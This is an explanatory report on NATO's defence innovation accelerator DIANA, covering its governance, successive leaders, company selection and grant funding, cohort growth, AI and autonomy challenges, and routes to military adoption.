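# The leadership of DIANA, NATO's defence innovation accelerator

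## What DIANA is and who has authority over it

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a NATO body that selects young technology companies and helps them adapt their products for military use. An accelerator is a fixed-length programme that gives start-ups money, coaching and introductions to customers and investors. DIANA publishes defence or security problems, which it calls challenges, and companies from NATO countries propose solutions. The winners, which DIANA calls innovators, receive grants, mentors and access to test sites. The 2026 programme took in 150 companies, the largest group up to then, according to NATO DIANA (2026).

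DIANA looks for dual-use technology, meaning products with both civilian and military applications. NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025) lists areas of interest including artificial intelligence and autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology, hypersonic systems and space. Companies receive training and test their technology at a network of 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres, according to NATO DIANA's figures for 2026. The sites and centres are in existing universities and research centres, which applied to join through their national defence ministries, so DIANA depends on governments for its network as well as its money.

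NATO wanted such a body because much of the technology that matters to armed forces now comes from firms that do not normally sell to them. In March 2021 a group of outside experts advised NATO to set up a network of innovation centres and find new ways of financing innovation (NATO, *Innovation and technology adoption*, 2026). Three months later the leaders of the member countries agreed to do both. David van Weel, then in charge of emerging security challenges at NATO, told reporters that the alliance had to reach the places where innovation happens and "not just big defence companies" (Janes, *NATO countries to finance disruptive technologies with EUR70 million-a-year fund*).

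The financing half of that agreement became the NATO Innovation Fund, which is a separate organisation. It is a EUR 1 billion venture capital fund that buys shares in companies and in other venture funds, whereas DIANA gives grants of up to EUR 400,000 and leaves ownership with the founders, according to NATO's *Innovation Support Mechanisms*. All 32 NATO countries belong to DIANA, but only 24 put money into the fund, not including the United States, Canada and France. A Canadian start-up can therefore win a DIANA grant but is outside the group of countries where the fund invests. The fund has its own investment team and its own leaders, who took part in a meeting of the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026, according to NATO (2026). The two organisations still cooperate, with the fund giving priority to companies that have gone through DIANA if they are headquartered in one of the 24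 countries.

### Founding dates and offices

Depending on the source, DIANA began in 2021, 2022 or 2023. Each year marks a different step:

- In June 2021, at the Brussels summit, NATO leaders agreed to launch DIANA. This was a political decision with no organisation behind it yet.
- On 1 April 2022 the North Atlantic Council approved the Charter, DIANA's founding rules. The date comes from NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), the work of the International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN), the external auditor of NATO bodies.
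- In 2023 operations started. DIANA launched its first three challenges in June and formally became a NATO body on 1 July. On that day only the managing director held a regular NATO civilian post; everyone else was on a temporary contract or on loan from a government.
- Before the June 2025 summit in The Hague, DIANA completed its three-year start-up phase. NATO's *Managing Director DIANA* (2026), the vacancy notice for the top post published in July 2026, counts the three years from 2022.

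Sources give different dates for the Charter's approval. DIANA's accounts for 2024 give March 2022, while NATO (2022) gives the Madrid summit that June. The auditors' date fits NATO's timeline, in which foreign ministers endorsed the Charter in April and heads of state and government endorsed it again in Madrid. The March date may refer to the paper that went to the Council, or it may be a mistake.

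DIANA has three locations. The European regional office, where the managing director is based, opened in London in March 2023 at an innovation centre of Imperial College London. The United Kingdom hosts it in partnership with Estonia (NATO, 2023). Estonia's part of the partnership is a regional hub in Tallinn, which opened in May 2024. The North American regional office opened in Halifax, Canada, in October 2024. DIANA's staff grew from 65 in 2024 to about 90, civilian and military, by July 2026.

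### The chain of authority

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political decision-making body, has overall authority over DIANA. Every member country has a seat on the Council. NATO has described DIANA both as an "independent NATO body" and as a subsidiary body, and both descriptions are accurate because DIANA has its own Board, budget and staff but works under the Council. The Council approved DIANA's Charter, and only the Council can amend it. It also receives reports on DIANA's activities and takes note of the yearly audit.

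In practice the Council's supervision can be light. For the 2023 and 2024 audits, the Secretary General (NATO's top official) used a "silence procedure", under which he sent the papers to the member countries and treated them as agreed unless someone objected by a deadline. He wrote in both covering letters that he saw no need for further discussion (NATO, *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements*, 2025, and its successor). The Council seems to control DIANA mainly through the Charter, which limits what everyone below the Council may do.

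The Board of Directors governs DIANA. The government of each of the 32 countries picks one representative. In Romania, for example, a minister's order named Horia-Răzvan Botiș, who is also a substitute member for the fund, according to 2B Security Forum's *Horia Razvan BOTIS* (2026). The members elect a chair from among the national officials and officers involved. They chose a retired Swedish general for 2025–2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Gyllensporre new chairman of the board at NATO DIANA*. The Board approves the Strategic Direction, which sets DIANA's objectives and the problems it works on, and makes the final decision on the annual budget.

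Below the Board, a Finance Committee reviews the budget before the Board votes on it. The committee can also make some decisions itself, such as allowing DIANA to buy something without the usual competitive bidding. Both bodies receive regular information about DIANA's work. DIANA's accounts for 2024 mention a monthly report to the governing body on performance and risks.

The managing director heads the DIANA Executive, the staff who run the organisation day to day. The Secretary General formally appoints the director, but the 32 countries supervise the director through the Board. The contract lasts three years and can be extended by up to two. Seven people report directly to the director and about 90 indirectly. As of late October 2026, the acting managing director was Jyoti Hirani-Driver, whom The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation*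 (2026) quoted in that role.

According to NATO's vacancy notice, the director prepares the budget and the Strategic Direction, develops internal policies, manages the staff, sets measurable targets and reports on them to the Board, briefs the Council and acts as DIANA's public face. NATO also asked candidates to write two pages on the main difficulties of the job, including how to pursue both the quality of innovation and the building of capacity across the alliance. These aims can conflict. A director who cared only about quality would back the best companies wherever they were, but every country on the Board has an interest in seeing its own start-ups and test centres develop.

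Under the Charter, the managing director and two deputy directors lead the Executive. One deputy must be a serving general or admiral and the other a NATO international civilian (a regular member of NATO's civilian staff). In May 2024 the Board approved two officers as military deputies, one for Europe and one for North America. The auditors later criticised this departure from the Charter, which provides for only one. Both officers were voluntary national contributions, meaning their governments lent them to DIANA.

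DIANA has since added senior managers in more corporate roles. In 2024 it advertised for a chief commercial officer, who would report to the managing director and give the Board data on how well companies were bringing products to market, according to NATO DIANA (2024). It also sought its first chief technology officer, whose duties would include managing the challenge managers and drafting the technical part of the Strategic Direction with the managing director (NATO DIANA, *Chief Technology Officer*, 2024).

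Challenge managers have more power than their place in the hierarchy suggests. Each designs a challenge, runs the selection of companies and decides which of them continue to the next stage. The managing director appoints them and, under the Charter, must delegate budgetary and financial authority over each challenge to its manager. A challenge manager must refuse to go ahead unless several countries, or NATO itself, are likely to adopt the result, the technology has both civilian and military uses, and the product looks commercially viable.

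### From a military need to a funded challenge

The 2023 surveillance challenge shows how these powers work together. On 12 December 2022 the Board agreed that DIANA would concentrate in 2023 on energy resilience, secure information sharing, and sensing and surveillance. Sensing and surveillance means detecting and systematically observing events in physical and digital spaces, so that commanders know what is happening around them and can forecast what comes next. The choice of these areas was the core of the first Strategic Direction, and it left open what kind of device or software might meet each need. The Executive then had to turn each area into a problem that a start-up could solve. It launched three pilot challenges in June 2023, a little later than the spring date it had planned.

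In 2023 NATO's military budget pre-financed DIANA's operations, including the pilots, which is not how the rules now say DIANA should be funded. Most of this money was an interest-free loan of EUR 22 million from the alliance's military headquarters in Europe. DIANA repaid EUR 15.3 million in 2024 and still owed about EUR 10 million at the end of that year. Its regular budget began in 2024 at EUR 30 million, of which it spent EUR 24.7 million. All member countries contribute, in the same proportions as they do to NATO's common funding. DIANA asked them for EUR 50 million for 2025.

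A need that a country raises today goes through more steps. Every two years, the managing director and the chief technology officer consult the member countries and draft a new Strategic Direction, which the Board then approves. A challenge manager develops a challenge that fits the Strategic Direction and, after approval, publishes a call for solutions. Meanwhile, the managing director draws up the annual budget, the Finance Committee reviews it and the Board approves it. The managing director then gives the challenge manager authority over the challenge's money.

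The six challenges for DIANA's 2027 programme include autonomy for unmanned systems. DIANA said it based the six on technological developments and market potential as well as the priorities of NATO and its members, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO DIANA announces six new challenges for 2027* (2026). Since 2025, the managing director has also had to take account of NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which member countries aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months.

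The Board can refuse a draft, but the managing director's staff write it, and this probably gives the director more influence over DIANA's priorities than a list of formal powers would suggest. The formal division, as it appears in the vacancy notice and the 2024 audit, is this:

| Decision | Who takes it |
| --- | --- |
| Amending the Charter | North Atlantic Council |
| Strategic Direction | Board |
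| Annual budget | Board, after review by the Finance Committee |
| Staffing plan | Board |
| Waiving competitive bidding | Board or Finance Committee |
| Appointing staff | Managing director |
| Internal operating procedures | Managing director, within rules from the Board and Council |
| Spending within a challenge | Challenge manager, on authority from the managing director |

The division of authority is less clear on some matters. Under the Charter, the Executive writes the detailed rules for grants and the Board only has to note them, but in practice the Board approved the grant procedures. The Executive and the auditors disagreed about personnel rules. The Executive argued that it could issue staff directives without the Board's approval, and pointed to one from 2023 that let the managing director give temporary staff a say in hiring. The auditors replied that such a directive could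 not override one that the Board had approved. So although the Charter grants the Executive a "high degree of flexibility and freedom to operate", the managing director can fill gaps in the rules but cannot override a rule that the Board has already adopted.

The Council similarly limits the Board's authority. The Board's approved staffing plans included challenge managers on loan from governments, but the Charter calls for DIANA to hire challenge managers directly as NATO international civilians. The Executive considered the two compatible and said it would recommend an amendment to make that clear. NATO's auditors replied that only the Council could make such an amendment.

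## The people who have led DIANA

Deeph Chana, a physicist from Imperial College London, is DIANA's only permanent managing director so far. He served from May 2023 to June 2025. Interim or acting directors led the DIANA Executive before him, and again from his departure until at least late October 2026. NATO advertised the post in July 2026 but does not appear to have announced an appointment by early December.

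| Period | Head of the DIANA Executive | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 or earlier, to 1 May 2023 | David van Weel | Interim |
| 2 May 2023 to early June 2025 | Deeph Chana | Managing director |
| June 2025 | Jyoti Hirani-Driver | Acting |
| 1 July 2025 to between December 2025 and February 2026 | James Appathurai | Interim |
| February 2026 or earlier, to at least late October 2026 | Jyoti Hirani-Driver | Acting |

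### Setting up the organisation

Van Weel ran DIANA alongside his main job at NATO. Before joining NATO, he advised the Dutch prime minister on foreign policy and defence from 2016 to 2020, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *David van Weel*. He was already interim managing director when the Board chose DIANA's first areas of work in December 2022. NATO (2022) quoted him as saying the choice gave the Executive "clear guidance" for its pilot programmes.

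Kadi Silde led the transition team that prepared DIANA's launch. She took that job in July 2022, according to a speaker biography from GLOBSEC, a security think tank. She had spent the previous three years as undersecretary for defence policy at the Estonian Ministry of Defence, responsible for policy planning, intelligence coordination and relations with NATO and the EU. By September 2023 she was DIANA's chief operating officer (ICDS, *Kadi Silde*, 2023), a post Hirani-Driver later held.

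Van Weel symbolically handed over to Chana at the opening of the London office on 30 March 2023. Chana started the job on 2 May.

### Deeph Chana

Soon after starting the job, Chana told Defense News that he had worked with Philips on Blu-ray, the video disc format, early in his career. He later ran a British government unit that funded science and technology to counter security threats, and then spent more than a decade working with young technology companies. At Imperial he directed the Institute for Security Science and Technology and co-directed a centre for financial technology, according to the CDA Institute's *Professor Deeph Chana*.

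He had also chaired NATO's Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for three years, as NATO noted when it introduced him. This was probably the group of outside experts that recommended a network of innovation centres in March 2021. If so, Chana had helped propose the kind of organisation he now had to build.

In the Defense News interview he said that DIANA's wider mission was to make society more resilient and secure, which included dealing with global risks such as climate change. He wanted to bring industry, government and universities together, and to develop technologies that would make conflict less likely and limit its effects. He also criticised established thinking about defence. DIANA was "about disrupting the vision of defense", he said, and he did not want to encourage people who were content with the present system and saw DIANA only as a way to make it run faster.

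His goals for the first year were more practical. He wanted DIANA to reach its initial operating capability before NATO's July 2023 summit in Vilnius, launch the pilot challenges and welcome a first group of companies. He hoped the network of more than 100 accelerator sites and test centres would keep growing. He also cared a good deal about DIANA's internal culture, which he wanted to be agile, diverse and attractive to talented people.

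None of these goals concerned purchases by armed forces. That is weak evidence about Chana's priorities, because DIANA had not yet selected any companies, so military customers had nothing to buy. He did say he wanted innovators who could apply one technology to both civilian and tactical military problems, and who could attract further investment.

### Chana's departure

DIANA announced on its news page in early June 2025 that Chana had left. Sifted's *Head of NATO tech accelerator departs amid broader tech turnover* (2025) described the announcement as quiet. Chana had remained a professor at Imperial while he ran DIANA, and he planned to continue working on resilience and entrepreneurship in Imperial's business school.

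The public explanations cited DIANA's stage of development. Its head of communications told Sifted that it had reached "a natural transition point" after the start-up phase. Chana similarly said that DIANA was now mature enough operationally to enter its next phase. He called it an honour to have set up the accelerator and said he would support it from outside. Dennis Gyllensporre, the Board's chair, thanked him for his contributions and wished him success.

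The timing fits this account, since the start-up phase ended that same month. But it is unclear from the statements Sifted quoted whether Chana or NATO decided on his departure. Alongside his exit, Sifted also described turnover at the NATO Innovation Fund, which had lost three of its five original partners in a year, but it did not report a common cause for the departures.

### James Appathurai

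Hirani-Driver filled in for less than a month before Appathurai became interim managing director on 1 July. Sraders (2025) wrote in *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup* that Appathurai had spent nearly 15 years at NATO, which looks too low. The career history in NATO's *James Appathurai* (2024) implies about 27 years. After four years at Canada's defence department, he worked in NATO's policy planning and speechwriting section from 1998 and was the alliance's spokesperson from 2004 to 2010. He later held a senior political post and served as special representative to Central Asia and the Caucasus.

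From September 2021 he was deputy assistant secretary general for innovation, hybrid and cyber. ("Hybrid" threats combine military and non-military means, such as sabotage and disinformation.) The job covered policy on new technologies, cyber security, energy security and the protection of critical infrastructure. He therefore knew NATO's committees and national officials far better than most people from start-ups could, but his biography lists no experience of running or investing in a company.

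Appathurai summed up his plans for DIANA as "more defence, more NATO and more rapid adoption". Gyllensporre welcomed the appointment, saying that Appathurai would bring DIANA's companies into NATO's work on rapid adoption.

Appathurai discussed his aims in an interview for *NATO DIANA* (2025), published by DSEI Gateway, the news service of a London defence trade show. He said that the war in Ukraine and NATO countries' decision to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP had changed the setting in which DIANA worked. He would measure success partly by how quickly its companies won contracts and their products came into effective use. He also wanted their technology to mature through testing and contact with military users, and people across the alliance to think of DIANA as the "first port of call" for defence innovation. No further accelerator sites were planned.

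"More defence" still included civilian companies. Appathurai told DSEI Gateway that DIANA was trying to create opportunities for firms that had not necessarily thought about defence, which is close to what Chana had said two years earlier. They differed mainly over the existing defence system. Chana wanted to change how people thought about defence and was wary of simply speeding things up, whereas Appathurai wanted DIANA to work more closely with NATO and get products into service sooner.

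### Jyoti Hirani-Driver

Hirani-Driver came to DIANA from the British government. She had been a counter-terrorism adviser during the rise of the Islamic State group, and said the experience convinced her that governments needed to work with the technology industry. In 2018 she became chief of staff at the Ministry of Defence's innovation directorate. There she helped secure GBP 1.1 billion in research funding for artificial intelligence, autonomous systems, hypersonics and space infrastructure, according to *NATO’s DIANA program brings startups into the future of defense* (Çıtak, 2025), which draws on her interview with the technology site TNW.

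She was still speaking as chief operating officer in that interview, which was published around the time Chana left. She wanted DIANA to reach start-ups that did not realise how useful their civilian products could be to armed forces. She also wanted military buyers, who had long relied on large contractors, to have more choice, although she said those contractors still had an important role. She wanted the companies to do more than finish the programme, saying that "success means seeing their tech in action".

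Hirani-Driver was both chief operating officer and civilian deputy director when Chana left, so she was an obvious choice to fill in. Her second period in charge began between 10 December 2025, when NATO DIANA quoted Appathurai as interim managing director in its announcement of the 150 companies for 2026, and 11 February 2026, when she gave a keynote speech as acting managing director at DIANA's Defence and Security Days in Munich. The news list on NATO DIANA's *Press & Media* page, which runs from 19 December 2025 to mid-June 2026, contains no announcement of the change, and there seems to be no public explanation of why Appathurai's interim term ended.

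DIANA has not been consistent about her title. Its account of the Munich event called her both acting managing director and managing director (NATO DIANA, 2026). In May, it again left out "acting" when it announced the first five companies chosen for Mission Track, the follow-on stage of the 2026 programme (NATO DIANA, 2026). It was using "acting" again by 2 September, in its announcement of the full group of 15 (NATO DIANA, 2026). The shorter title was almost certainly loose usage rather than a promotion, because NATO advertised the job in July and DIANA was still calling her acting director two weeks after applications closed.

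Her speech in Munich was about adoption. She said the race would be won by those who learned, adapted and delivered to the front line faster than their competitors, and that military size and firepower would not decide it. She described DIANA's part as finding the best technology in any of the 32 countries so that the alliance could "run as one". In September she said that Mission Track companies were working on needs that member countries had expressed, including in that year's Ankara summit declaration.

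### The 2026 recruitment

Applications for the permanent post closed on 17 August 2026, and NATO expected to hold the selection in October at its Brussels headquarters. The successful candidate would need a security clearance and medical approval before the appointment took effect, so a gap between selection and a public announcement would not be surprising. Hirani-Driver was still in charge in late October, and there appears to be no public evidence of a change since then.

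NATO asked candidates for at least 15 years of relevant experience, including 10 in increasingly senior leadership posts. They had to know the alliance's political environment and understand start-ups and their investors. Chana's background was stronger in start-ups and investment, and Appathurai's in alliance politics. Military service and experience of investing in start-ups were desirable but not essential. NATO also said it would reject any application written with the help of generative AI.

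The vacancy notice lists three main challenges for the new director. The first is to get armed forces to adopt more of the innovators' products. Another is to satisfy many different interested parties while keeping the organisation agile and able to grow.

### The chairs of the Board

The Board first met in October 2022, and in December it elected Barbara McQuiston of the United States as its first chair. Imre Porkoláb, the Hungarian defence ministry's commissioner for defence innovation, became vice-chair.

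McQuiston had spent nearly a decade at DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk military research, and more than thirty years in industry launching technology companies, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Announces U.S. Representative to NATO DIANA Board of Directors*. As deputy chief technology officer for science and technology, she had overseen the Pentagon's basic research and its relations with university laboratories. She seems to have handed over that job when she joined the Board, although NATO still listed it as her title in December.

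The US announcement described DIANA as modelled on DARPA. The comparison fits DIANA's challenge managers best, since DARPA also gives individual programme managers a lot of control over what they fund. McQuiston was appointed to the Board for four years from 31 October 2022, but she served as chair for a shorter time.

On 26 September 2024 the Board elected Gyllensporre, a retired Swedish lieutenant general, as its chair from 1 January 2025. Sweden had joined NATO only that March. Gyllensporre had been chief of defence staff and head of special forces, according to IT Arena's *Dr. Dennis Gyllensporre*, and then commanded the United Nations force in Mali for three years. Nordic Defence Sector reported that the force had more than 13,000 personnel from 60 countries. He now teaches security policy and strategy at the Swedish Defence University.

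After his election, Gyllensporre said he wanted DIANA to stay focused on the operational needs of military units while developing shared solutions that would benefit every member country (Swedish Defence University, *New Chairman of NATO Diana's Board*, 2024). His term covers 2025 and 2026. DIANA does not appear to have named a successor by early December 2026, but the Board may already have chosen one, since it elected Gyllensporre three months before he started.

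### From building a network to adoption

The public emphasis of DIANA's leaders changed between 2023 and 2026. Chana talked about offices, test centres, culture and a first group of companies. Appathurai and Hirani-Driver talked mostly about contracts and delivery to military users, as did other senior staff. In Munich, Kadri Tammai, who heads the accelerator programme, told companies that the main problem was an "adoption deficit", not a lack of innovation. DIANA devoted the second day of the event to adoption.

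The change of director was not the main reason for this. Gyllensporre was already stressing operational needs in September 2024, nine months before Chana left. Hirani-Driver made her remarks about seeing technology in action while she was still Chana's chief operating officer, or just after. NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan then gave any director a reason to stress speed. By mid-2025, DIANA had also been running long enough for companies to have completed the programme, so it was reasonable to ask whether anyone was buying from them.

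The earlier aim survives in part, as the 2026 vacancy notice still lists building up innovation across the alliance among the director's main tasks. The next director will therefore have to maintain the network that Chana started while getting more out of it.

The three leaders said less about AI and autonomy than one might expect from DIANA's list of technologies. Hirani-Driver has the most direct record in these fields, through the British research funding she helped to secure. Appathurai's previous division at NATO worked on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. But neither he nor Chana gave a specific plan for AI or autonomous systems in their interviews, Appathurai's with DSEI Gateway and Chana's with Defense News. Chana spoke about emerging technologies in general, and Appathurai about what would help companies in any field win military customers.

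## How DIANA chooses and funds companies

DIANA runs its main competition once a year. It publishes the challenges in June, picks the winning companies around December and starts working with them in January. Each company gets EUR 100,000 and six months of coaching in Phase 1, and can then compete for up to EUR 300,000 more in Phase 2. Those sums have stayed the same since the first yearly intake, even though the number of companies has more than tripled.

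### Applying

Applicants have little more than a month to respond. The call for the 2027 programme opened on 1 June 2026 and closed on 3 July (NATO DIANA, 2026). The previous year's call opened on 2 June and closed on 11 July (NATO DIANA, 2025).

Companies of any size can apply, but NATO DIANA says start-ups and smaller firms with little defence experience benefit most. Universities and non-profit groups cannot take part. The technology must have reached at least level 4 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which roughly means it works in a laboratory. Applicants must disclose who owns and controls them. Rejected applicants can apply again, but companies from earlier cohorts cannot, according to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*.

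The selection has three rounds:

1. Evaluators score a short proposal on how well it fits the challenge, and whether the technology is sound, feasible and dual-use.
2. Companies that pass submit a longer proposal. Evaluators now also consider novelty, military relevance and impact, the commercial plan and the resources the company needs.
3. The remaining companies present their ideas online to a panel, which applies the same criteria as in round two. A challenge manager sits on it with technical, military and commercial experts.

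DIANA lists these criteria but does not say how much each one counts, so it is hard to tell whether a very good civilian product with a modest military use would beat a less impressive one that armed forces badly need.

### What a selected company receives

A winning company signs a framework agreement with DIANA and then a separate agreement for Phase 1. Under the 2024 terms, quoted in NATO's audit for that year, DIANA paid the full EUR 100,000 thirty days after signature. The company then had six months from the programme's kick-off to improve its proposed product, and one more month to report its progress in a self-assessment of the technology's maturity, defence application and commercial prospects.

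DIANA told the auditors that it expected companies to use the Phase 1 money mainly to take part in the programme. It monitors participation and can exclude companies that do not turn up. The grant therefore probably pays for staff time and travel as much as for engineering.

Each company works with one of the accelerator sites. It can also draw on more than 600 mentors with military, technical or business experience, according to NATO DIANA's account of the 2026 kick-off.

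Testing has its own budget. Under the 2024 terms, a company agreed a test plan and a price with DIANA, which paid the full amount within 30 days of the agreement. After the tests, the company had 30 days to submit a report and proof of payment. DIANA could demand the money back if the tests did not happen. (The auditors found its checks on spending weak.)

At the end of Phase 1, DIANA chooses a small number of companies for Phase 2. In 2024 each received EUR 300,000 in two equal payments. DIANA made the first within two weeks of the agreement taking effect and the second in December, but only if the company had met its milestones. The company could spend the money only on the project it had proposed, and a DIANA official followed its progress.

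The 2026 amounts are the same, but DIANA has reorganised the second stage and renamed it Mission Track. It lasts five to seven months, and companies need to show strong defence interest and a fit with member countries' needs. In June DIANA admitted the five companies it thought would benefit most from immediate help, and in August it admitted ten more. They can get extra money for testing. DIANA has not said publicly whether it still pays the EUR 300,000 in two parts, although it told the auditors in 2025 that instalments suited Phase 2.

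### One company's route through the programme

The British company JET Connectivity builds an AI-driven 5G mesh network designed for places where communications are unreliable or under attack. Devices in a mesh pass signals to one another, so the network can keep working when some of them fail.

JET Connectivity's proposal was one of more than 3,600 that DIANA received in the summer of 2025. In December DIANA selected 150 companies, or about one for every 24 proposals. JET Connectivity spent Phase 1 with an accelerator site in Finland run by VTT, a research organisation. On 29 May 2026 DIANA named it among the first five companies for Mission Track. By September DIANA had filled all 15 places (NATO DIANA, 2026), taking one in ten of the 150 companies, or roughly one for every 240 proposals.

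JET Connectivity can receive at most EUR 400,000 from the two stages, plus testing money. That is useful to a small company but would probably pay only a few engineers for a year. JET's founder, James Thomas, said the company had "surged forward in capability" thanks in part to DIANA's funding, mentoring and contacts. DIANA published his comment to advertise its next call, so the comment is not strong evidence of the programme's effect.

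The same maximum applied to the first cohort. DIANA chose 44 companies for it in late 2023, and ten reached Phase 2 (Albon, 2024, *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance*). The other 34 could receive at most EUR 100,000 plus any testing money.

### Growth since the first cohort

| Programme year | Challenges | Applications | Phase 1 companies | Phase 2 companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
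| 2024 | 3 | 1,300 | 44 | 10 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2,600 | 73 or 74 | 14 or 15 |
| 2026 | 10 | More than 3,600 | 150 | 15 |
| 2027 | 6 | Not announced | Not announced | Not yet chosen |

The pilot challenge on surveillance focused on undersea sensing, according to *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech* (Sprenger, 2023). The 1,300 applications came from about 1,200 companies, according to ITAPA, a Slovak technology conference where a DIANA representative spoke.

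For 2025, DIANA replaced the pilots with five broader topics: health and human performance, data and information security, critical infrastructure and logistics, energy, and sensing and surveillance. Cowan, in *NATO's DIANA moves to Phase 2 with focus on rapid adoption*, counted 74 companies in Phase 1 and 14 in Phase 2. DSEI Gateway reported 73 and 15, and Science Business' *Innovators hope Nato’s Diana scheme will open doors* also gave 73 for Phase 1. The auditors counted 74 Phase 1 agreements in 2024, so one company may have dropped out after signing.

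DSEI Gateway also attributed 3,680 applicants to the 2025 cohort, which looks like a mistake because its article *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026* gives the same number for the 2026 cohort. The 2026 call had already closed when Appathurai gave the earlier interview, so the newer figure was probably assigned to the wrong year.

The 150 companies in the 2026 cohort come from 24 countries, which leaves eight NATO members without one. DIANA took fifteen companies for each of the ten challenges, according to Navy Leaders' *NATO DIANA Reveals Largest-Ever Cohort For 2026 Challenge Programme*. The even split suggests that DIANA set the number of places per challenge in advance and did not rank all applicants together. A company's chances would then depend partly on how many others applied to the same challenge.

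DIANA does not appear to have announced the 2027 cohort by early December 2026. It announced the previous one on 10 December, so this is not a sign of delay. The six topics for 2027 are human survivability, autonomy, sensing and data processing, resilience of operations, logistics, and countermeasures for air defence.

Phase 1 has grown much faster than Phase 2. Phase 1 grants, at EUR 100,000 per company, rose from a total of EUR 4.4 million for the first cohort to EUR 15 million for the 2026 cohort. Phase 2 grants rose only from EUR 3 million to EUR 4.5 million. As a result, a Phase 1 company's chance of reaching Phase 2 fell from 23% to 10%.

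The small number of Phase 2 places is slightly at odds with the emphasis DIANA's recent leaders have put on adoption, because Phase 2 is the stage most directly concerned with it. But DIANA also helps companies outside Phase 2 find military customers, and it has added other routes to a contract. The number of places could also be small because few products are ready for serious military trials after six months.

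### How much of the budget reaches companies

In 2024 DIANA awarded EUR 7.4 million in Phase 1 agreements, EUR 3 million in Phase 2 agreements and about EUR 1 million for testing. Its total expenses that year were EUR 24.5 million, up from EUR 9.4 million in 2023.

The awards add up to EUR 11.4 million, or 47% of expenses. The share of spending that companies received may be different, because an award is a commitment to pay and the expense may fall in a different year. The 74 Phase 1 agreements almost certainly belong to the cohort that started in January 2025. If DIANA signed them late in 2024, some of the payments may have gone out in 2025. A better estimate would need a breakdown of grants paid. The comparison still suggests that a large part of the budget went on other things, presumably including staff, offices and the accelerator network.

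### AI and autonomous systems

None of the three pilot challenges was specifically about AI. The 2026 programme had one challenge on autonomy and unmanned systems and another on data-assisted decision-making. If Navy Leaders' figure is right, these two challenges account for 30 of the 150 companies. For 2027, DIANA asked for autonomy that works across domains such as land, sea and air, and for advanced data processing for intelligence and surveillance.

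AI also turns up in products for other purposes, as in JET Connectivity's network. Three other companies give an idea of the range:

- SkyFi, an American company in the data-assisted decision-making group, runs a platform for information about the Earth's surface. Its Mission Track project is meant to help commanders decide how to move people and equipment in a crisis.
- HonuWorx, from Aberdeen in Scotland, makes uncrewed underwater systems that inspect and work on equipment on the seabed without a ship above them. It joined the 2025 cohort under critical infrastructure and logistics.
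- MyLanguage, from California, makes a voice translator that covers 23 languages and works without a network connection. It joined the same cohort under data and information security.

Lieutenant Colonel Strbik, a DIANA officer, said in NATO DIANA's *Autonomy & Unmanned Systems* that the 2026 autonomy companies stood out for their focus on deployment in contested environments, where an enemy is trying to interfere.

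DIANA's most direct military use of AI so far came through a separate competition. In April 2026 it launched the Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters challenge with Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. It asked for AI and other software to improve modelling and simulation, wargaming and "targeting support" (NATO DIANA, 2026). The products had to work with platforms like Maven Smart System NATO, an AI-enabled system that combines data from many sources to help staff follow events, plan operations and choose targets.

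This was a Dynamic Challenge, DIANA's format for urgent needs and mature products. It differs from the yearly programme in several ways. Companies had only about two weeks to apply, and the winners do not go through the accelerator. NATO DIANA (2026) announced ten winners on 9 July, among them Hadean, Onebrief and Picogrid. Each receives EUR 100,000 to connect its software to a cloud environment and demonstrate it in a simulated operation by December 2026. NATO commands will then assess the results. DIANA can award contracts for longer trials, and possibly full deployment, without another competition, according to NATO DIANA's *What happens after the demonstration to Allied Command Operations and NATO stakeholders?*

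Software that supports targeting can influence decisions about what to attack, so the rules for its use matter. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. DIANA's published selection criteria do not mention these principles, and neither do its announcements of the Decision Superiority challenge and its winners. There appears to be no public statement that companies must follow the principles to receive funding.

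DIANA may still apply the principles. Its mandate requires it to follow relevant NATO strategies, which would include the AI strategy, and a NATO command that deployed the software would have its own obligations. Unpublished contracts could also contain requirements. But outsiders cannot currently check whether DIANA tests a product against the principles before funding it.

### The Rapid Adoption Service

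Even after a successful trial, a company may have to compete again for the order, and a start-up may run out of money before that process ends. DIANA set up the Rapid Adoption Service to shorten this step.

A country or NATO body first tells DIANA about a need that one of DIANA's innovators might meet. DIANA's legal and commercial staff then write a specification with the customer and set up an "opt-in programme", which lets DIANA sign a research or prototype contract on the country's behalf. Other member countries can join later. If the prototype works, the customers can buy the product without holding another competition.

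DIANA's original selection then partly replaces a normal procurement competition. This saves time, but it also makes the selection more important, because a company that isn't chosen for a DIANA cohort could lose access to later orders as well as a grant.

MyLanguage used this route. It spent its first six months in the programme with the MassChallenge accelerator in Boston. The British Ministry of Defence then asked DIANA to help find a translation tool for medical teams working without reliable communications. DIANA awarded the company a contract on Britain's behalf, and a British military medical unit began pilot trials, according to NATO DIANA (2025).

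NATO DIANA (2026) announced in April that HonuWorx had received the first research and development contract under the service, for Canada's defence research agency. The company originally designed its system for the offshore oil industry. Canada wants to know whether the system could maintain power and data equipment in deep water. HonuWorx is studying how to make it work at greater depths and building a simulation of possible missions.

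Both contracts come before any large purchase. Britain is trying out a prototype, and Canada is paying for an engineering study. DIANA's announcements did not give the value of either contract.

### The investor network

Grants of this size will not fund a hardware company through to mass production, so most innovators also need private investors. DIANA already had an investor network in 2025. According to NATO (2026), it opened a more formal version, the Capital Network, in London on 27 April 2026, at an event attended by NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska.

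Venture funds, state-backed funds, corporate investors and wealthy individuals can apply if they are headquartered in a NATO country and have a relevant investment record. DIANA screens them before they sign its investment principles, according to its *Trusted capital for dual-use innovation across the Alliance*. Members get early access to DIANA's companies, introductions to other investors and briefings from defence ministries on what armed forces want to buy.

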